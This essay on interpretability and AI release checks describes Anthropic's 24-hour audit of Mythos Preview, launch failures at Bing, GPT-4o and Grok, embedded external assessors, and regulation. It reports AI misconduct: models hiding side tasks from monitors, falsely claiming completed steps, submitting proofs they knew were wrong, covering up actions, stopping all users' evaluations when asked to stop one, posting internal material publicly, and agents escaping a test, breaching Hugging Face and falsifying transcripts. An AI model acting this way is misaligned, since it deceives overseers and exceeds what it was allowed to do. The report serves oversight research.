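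A company can check whether an old dictionary still fits an updated model by measuring its reconstruction error on both versions of the model. If the error rises from 30% of the variance to 45%, the dictionary needs retraining. A rise from 30% to 31% is reassuring but not conclusive, since a new feature that is rarely active would barely affect the average.

### The 24-hour test of Mythos Preview

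Anthropic has published one detailed account of an interpretability team helping to run a time-limited check before a model's release, in this case to the company's own staff, not the public. Anthropic had previously let staff use a new version as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. Mythos Preview was so much more capable that Anthropic worried a misaligned version could damage its systems from the inside. In February 2026, it therefore kept the first usable version out of its coding agents and similar tools for 24 hours and let only a small group test it.

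Specialists in alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen quick investigations in parallel. They did an automated behavioural audit, then repeated it while steering the model away from the idea that it was being tested. They measured how well the model could evade safeguards, how much it could work out without writing down its reasoning, and whether it deliberately underperformed on tests of dangerous abilities. They also replayed a week of real prompts from staff who used coding agents, and reviewed the model's recent behaviour in training. Security specialists tried to persuade it to steal its own weights or the company's root cryptographic keys.

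Of these eight investigations, only the steered audit clearly relied on the model's internals. The test therefore shows that a company can use steering in a one-day audit, but it doesn't show that a day is enough for a thorough internal inspection. Anthropic published its full assessment, including the SAE and NLA work, six weeks after staff got access to the model. With one launch a month, assessments of that length would overlap.

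The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. The model refused to steal weights or keys even under pressure, and once told a user about a malicious system prompt instead of obeying it. The warning signs were that it was better than its predecessor at completing secret side tasks without alerting a monitor, and that it sometimes claimed to have carried out steps it had not, or submitted mathematical proofs it knew were wrong. Research leaders reviewed the recommendation, and the company gave staff access on 24 February.

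The most concerning behaviour appeared only afterwards, when staff used the model under monitoring. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving early versions. Besides the escape and the cover-ups, one version shut down every user's evaluations of a certain kind after a researcher asked it to stop only one. Another posted internal technical material on a public website.

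Anthropic gives several reasons why the test missed this. Its automated auditor did not imitate very long sessions well, and many of the worst behaviours were too rare to appear without a large number of transcripts. Only a few testers had access, so they tried fewer kinds of work than staff did later. With only 24 hours, the team concentrated on the most blatant failures.

More computing power would have solved only part of the problem. Anthropic's monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million coding transcripts, so a test would have needed more than 3 million transcripts for a 95% chance of seeing one. An internal signal might have appeared more often than the cover-ups, but nobody has shown that it did. Anthropic still considers the test worthwhile and plans to repeat it, rehearse on earlier versions, and run more tests inside the tools its staff use.

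### Matching the check to the change

A company could divide its changes into three tiers. The times below are estimates, and each tier includes the checks above it.

| What changed | Checks before release | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt, settings, tools or code | Snapshot test of the input and settings; a few hundred replayed conversations, some of them hostile; existing probes | Under an hour |
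| Weights, through more post-training | Comparison with earlier versions using probes and the existing SAE; behavioural tests of anything suspicious | Two days |
| The underlying pretrained model | New SAE and NLA; audits by people who don't know what to expect; monitored staff use in long sessions | Several weeks |

Suppose a company makes 100 first-tier changes a year that take 1 hour of staff time each, 12 second-tier changes that take 40 hours each, and four third-tier changes that take 500 hours each. The total is 2,580 hours, or about one and a half full-time jobs. Spending 500 hours on each of the 116 changes would take 58,000 hours, or about 34 full-time jobs.

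The tier should depend on what the company changed, not on how much it expects users to notice. In June 2025 OpenAI released a version of its o4-mini model that was meant to improve the length of replies. It withdrew the version less than a week later because automated monitoring had detected more content flags. Even an update with a modest aim can have unintended effects if it changes the model's weights.

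Small changes can also add up. Suppose the model's praise for a sensible plan exceeds its praise for a reckless one by 3 points, and each of ten updates reduces the gap by 8%. No single update looks alarming, but together they shrink the gap to 1.3 points. The inspector should therefore compare each version with both its predecessor and a fixed older version. Any unexplained alarm, or unease among expert testers, should move a change up a tier.

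The GPT-4o update of April 2025 would have been easy to put in the wrong tier. OpenAI expected it to be "fairly subtle", and its release note mainly described better memory and problem-solving. A company that sorted updates by their expected effect might have released it with little inspection. OpenAI itself later concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". The rule proposed here would have required the two-day comparison because the update included new post-training. The comparison would probably have flagged the flattery if it included a suitable sycophancy probe. OpenAI would have had to run it on the finished update, because the individual changes had looked beneficial when staff tested them separately.

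The Grok code change belongs in the first tier. That tier's snapshot test and replayed threads would very likely have caught it, provided xAI had not exempted code changes. If the weights did not change, spending weeks on a new SAE would have added little.

The first tier also has to be quick enough to use on urgent fixes, because they can go wrong too. When OpenAI gave GPT-4o a new system prompt to reduce its flattery, an hour's test would have been a tolerable delay.

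## Would a warning from inside the model have stopped a launch?

Microsoft launched Bing Chat after a user had complained about it and OpenAI had advised waiting. OpenAI launched the GPT-4o update after its own testers had expressed unease. Both companies had already missed or overridden other warnings, so an alarming reading from inside either model would have helped only if they had taken it more seriously.

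### Would executives have listened?

A warning from inside the model would arguably have carried less weight than an insulting reply from the chatbot. Anyone can understand an insult, but a chart showing that one feature out of 2 million has risen by 30% needs explaining. An executive could reasonably ask how often that feature rises when nothing is wrong, and in early 2023 nobody could have answered. Even specialists have hesitated to act on such evidence. When investigators looked for models that were deliberately underperforming, their probes correctly identified one, but they didn't trust the probes enough to act. OpenAI, which had built the model, reportedly warned Microsoft in plain words, and Microsoft still went ahead.

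The opposite view is that OpenAI overruled the GPT-4o testers because they had no measurements to support their concerns. OpenAI describes the choice as whether to hold back an update with good results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". With a measured rise in flattery, the testers could have named the problem instead of reporting that the model "felt slightly off", and they would have had evidence to set against the good results.

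If the GPT-4o testers' worry was as vague as OpenAI says, a measurement from inside the model could have made a real difference. But if staff had already called the candidate too sycophantic, as the New York Times reports, then the executives had understood the warning and given more weight to the engagement figures, and a measurement would have added nothing new.

Some simple arithmetic shows how far a chart ought to move an executive. Suppose the testers' unease suggests a 5% chance that an update is bad, and an internal check flags 60% of bad updates and 10% of good ones. If the check flags this update, the chance that it is bad rises to

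0.05 × 0.6 / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 24%

Let C be the harm from delaying a good update and H the harm from releasing a bad one. Delay makes sense when the chance that the update is bad is above C / (C + H). An executive who thinks a bad update would do ten times as much harm as a delay should stop when that chance is above 9%, and would stop this one. An executive who thinks flattery is merely annoying, and only three times as harmful as a delay, should stop above 25% and would launch. If the check wrongly flagged 40% of good updates, a warning would raise the chance of a bad update only to 7%, and both executives would launch. An executive can therefore have sound reasons to ignore a new tool, and the company can remove those reasons only by measuring the tool's false alarms before it needs the tool.

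A warning based on the model's internals would almost certainly not have stopped the launch of Bing Chat. It might have delayed the GPT-4o update, though the odds were probably no better than even, and a behavioural test score would have had the same effect. The question barely applies to Grok, because its July posts followed a late-night code change, apparently with no launch meeting where someone could have presented a warning.

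### Have internal findings changed any release?

It is hard to find a public case of a company delaying, changing or withholding a release because of something it saw inside the model. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because companies rarely announce delays, and most published inspections come from Anthropic, which chooses what to describe.

Anthropic says it kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release mainly because of the model's hacking ability, which testers discovered by watching what it did rather than by looking inside it. The model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers by itself. The company adds that its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling increasingly dangerous models, did not require it to hold this one back. It also changed the model's training several times with the reckless behaviour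 of early versions in mind, which staff and monitoring software had found in transcripts.

Anthropic used several inspection tools in its safety assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. The assessment as a whole found that the model had become better at concealing sabotage and more inclined to act without permission when using a computer. Anthropic concluded that none of the increases in misaligned behaviour was serious enough to affect its deployment assessment. Its formal decision process focused mainly on capability. Specialist teams reported on whether the model could help with weapons, hacking or automated AI research, and another team criticised their report. The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive then decided what level of protection the model needed.

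An internal measurement helped reassure Anthropic about Mythos Preview. Anthropic judged that the model's 29% rate of unspoken evaluation awareness was low enough, together with its other evidence, for the company to have a reasonably comprehensive understanding of how the model behaves in unusual situations. That may well be right, but Anthropic had not applied this new method to earlier models, so it had no past figure for comparison.

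Internal findings have had a clearer effect on how companies repair models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues traced Opus 4.6's language-switching to faulty training data, and Anthropic fixed some training problems that its Mythos Preview monitor had revealed. A search for cancelled launches would miss this benefit, because a company can find and fix a fault and still launch the model on schedule.

Companies may also leave their monitoring tools switched off. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its monitor for the model's written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach if it had been running. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, helped investigate on site for six days. According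 to Henry, METR's 91-page report does not contain the words "activation" or "interpretability", and METR could not run the main model involved. The investigators relied on about 1,300 transcripts, even though the agents had looked for ways to falsify them. METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of those it evaluated. This is a good reason to collect evidence from activations as well, but companies may leave those monitors off too unless they are required to run them.

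### Should release depend on understanding?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for inspecting models in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wanted something like a brain scan for AI, with a high chance of revealing a wide range of faults, including lying, power-seeking and weaknesses that users could exploit. Developers would train the model by other methods and use the scan as an independent test of the result. He set a goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027 but feared that AI would advance faster than the scanning methods. He thought these methods were too undeveloped for governments to require scans yet, but he wanted governments to make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they used interpretability.

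Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding how models work. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring activations and finding the causes of bad behaviour. One reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, which increases the need for evidence from inside the model. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

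Some researchers are still hopeful. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers misread early evidence that models store concepts in a tangle. He works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and believes researchers can now understand most of the individual neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. In an early image model, almost none of the neurons in the last layer made sense, but 99 to 100% of them did after ordinary design improvements. He presents his view as a working hypothesis. Even if he is right, an inspector would still have to work out what the neurons do together, and could not have predicted from a label for each one how Sydney would behave after two hours of argument.

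In their May 2026 paper, Seth and Sankarapu looked at what governments ask companies to prove, reviewing 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks and examining seven closely. Some of these call for evidence that a model has no hidden objective or will not escape control, which behavioural tests cannot supply. None of the seven gave outside verifiers enough access to check every kind of claim it covered.

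Their remedy is a voluntary trial. The company makes a specific claim, for instance that its model reliably refuses detailed help with making biological weapons. Besides the usual refusal rates, it supplies three kinds of internal evidence:

- a probe that predicts from the activations whether a prompt calls for a refusal
- an experiment that identifies components whose removal makes refusals less common
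- a comparison showing that the relevant direction or mechanism appeared during safety training

Each piece of evidence must meet a standard set in advance. For example, removing the components must change the refusal rate by at least 1.5 standard deviations. If the rate normally varies with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, removing them must lower it by at least 6 points. An independent verifier then repeats the work in secure hardware with a fixed amount of computing, perhaps one chip for a day, and publishes the result even if the evidence doesn't hold up.

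The obvious objection is that the tools are not ready. In a December 2025 post that Henry quotes, interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind acknowledged that most current methods do poorly on the behaviour that matters most now, such as long reasoning by large models in complex settings. A verifier could replicate a probe experiment even though the probe tracks the wrong thing, and the company would then have an official-looking certificate for a claim nobody had tested. A company could also train its model to contain a neat mechanism that satisfies the verifier but does little in real use.

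Seth and Sankarapu accept that their plan might replace a weak behavioural test with a weak internal one, and they consider this the most serious objection to it. They respond by requiring all three kinds of evidence to agree and, if the trial fails, no longer asking companies to prove things that nobody can check. This is sensible, though three measurements of the same model can all be wrong in the same way. They also say they would reconsider if ordinary tests began to catch hidden objectives routinely, or if internal evidence proved no better than well-designed behavioural tests at distinguishing safe models from dangerous ones.

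Their argument has less force for Bing Chat, GPT-4o and Grok, whose faults were visible in their replies.

### What would make a warning binding?

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to block launches over bad behaviour, including on the basis of "proxy measurements", which would include a probe's score. This is close to a rule, but OpenAI set no threshold, so the decision is left to executives who may badly want to launch. A stricter rule might require an explanation before launch if the model's praise for a sensible plan exceeds its praise for a reckless one by less than 2 points. The company would have to choose that threshold before anyone saw the new model's score.

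Somebody also needs the power to enforce the rule, preferably somebody whose job does not depend on meeting the launch date. If updates launch unless someone objects, a worried tester has to win an argument the night before, whereas requiring the signature of the person in charge of auditing shifts that burden to the launch team. At Anthropic, the chief executive, who is also responsible for the business, was one of the two people who decided what protection Opus 4.6 needed. Requiring a signature also doesn't help if staff can bypass the person who gives it, as someone did at xAI in May 2025.

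Outside assessors could make a warning harder to hide. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. Its six members have company equipment and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), although it can require them to remove some sensitive details.

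Amodei had compared such assessors to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. Gyges also cites METR's statement that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges is right about authority, since a bank supervisor's authority comes from the law. But METR can still embarrass Anthropic by publishing, and an executive who knows that outsiders will describe an ignored warning has a reason to take it seriously.

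A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors, with these assignments:

- **Apollo Research**, which studies deception by AI, has a team of six for four months. It will assess whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would notice.
- **Goodfire** will analyse the internals of models to help monitor and debug training.
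- **METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- **Transluce**, a research organisation, will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating for reward, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

Of these assignments, only Goodfire's is explicitly about reading internals. Goodfire will publish findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may therefore be more useful for fixing models than for stopping a launch.

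OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September that assessors would have "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the actual access was very narrow. For example, none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages, which would probably be the quickest way to find out that a team had objected to a launch. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. The company may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for assessors also give the company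 time to fix problems before publication. If that period runs past the launch date, people will be using the model before they can read the warning.

Assessors who see only the finished model may also be too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach happened well before any final version existed. A check before release would not have prevented it, since the main model was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Bing Chat and the GPT-4o update harmed people only once they reached users, so a check just before release would have been early enough in those cases.

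Governments are also adding requirements. According to Anthropic, companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Six of them have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for "internal controls" are due a month later. In auditing, these are a company's own procedures, such as who has to approve a decision, and don't involve a model's activations.

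The European Union has gone furthest. Since August 2026, its AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, request technical access that can include source code, and restrict a model's availability. The Commission could probably use these powers to have experts read activations, but the Act does not oblige it to. Companies with the most capable models must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, but Seth and Sankarapu find that the evidence accepted in practice consists of behavioural tests and documents. They also report that California's governor vetoed a bill in 2024 that would have required outside safety assessments, and that the weaker law that replaced it relies on disclosure.

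None of these arrangements appears to make internal inspection a condition of release.

| Arrangement | Does it call for inspecting internals? | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Not explicitly | Apparently not, but METR can publish |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Yes, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers | Apparently not |
| Apollo Research, METR and Transluce at OpenAI | Not explicitly | Apparently not, but they can publish |
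| Auditors under the White House accord | Apparently not | Apparently not |
| EU AI Act | Allows it but does not require it | Yes, the Commission can restrict a model |

### Three possible gates

Suppose each company had been bound by one of three rules, and someone had the authority to enforce it.

Under the strictest rule, a company may release a model only if it understands the model well enough to rule out dangerous failures. This rule would have stopped Bing Chat, GPT-4o and Grok, along with every other large chatbot. It would have stopped both the good version of GPT-4o and the flattering one, so OpenAI would have learned nothing about the update from the result. A company facing such a rule would also be tempted to lower the standard until its models could pass.

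A more modest rule would require specified internal checks, such as a named set of probes and a comparison with the previous version, each with a threshold. The result would then depend on which checks were specified. No tested hostility probe existed in January 2023, so Bing Chat would probably have passed. A sycophancy probe would probably have stopped the GPT-4o update, but probably no one would have required one. OpenAI says the safety tests that could block a launch at the time focused mostly on harm by malicious users, and the same people would probably have left the same gap in a set of probes. For Grok, checks that ran only on new weights would have missed the code change.

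Under the third rule, behavioural tests would decide whether a model launches, and internal checks would support them. Replaying Deepa Gupta's argument in Bing's full configuration could well have produced more insults, and the poem test would probably have exposed GPT-4o's flattery. A few hundred hostile threads would very likely have exposed Grok's new instructions. This rule too depends on the choice of tests, but a company can write a new behavioural test in an afternoon when a complaint arrives, and an executive can read the replies.

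| | Bing Chat | GPT-4o update | Grok, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full understanding | Stopped, like every other model | Stopped, like every other model | Never released, so there would have been no July posts |
| Specified internal checks | Probably passed | Probably stopped if sycophancy was on the list, otherwise passed | Missed unless the checks covered code changes |
| Behavioural tests with internal support | Probably stopped if someone tested the complaint | Probably stopped if sycophancy was on the list | Very likely stopped if the tests covered code changes |

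Under the third rule, a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test could pass the behavioural part, and executives could dismiss the internal part as merely supporting evidence. A company could partly fix this weakness by letting an internal alarm delay a launch but not cancel it. If a probe or a comparison of versions crosses its threshold, the company postpones the launch for a fixed period, perhaps two days, while staff look for conversations that bring out the suspected fault. If they find none, the person responsible for auditing has to give a written reason for going ahead. With 12 updates a year and a false alarm on one in ten, the rule would cause two or three days of unnecessary delay a year.
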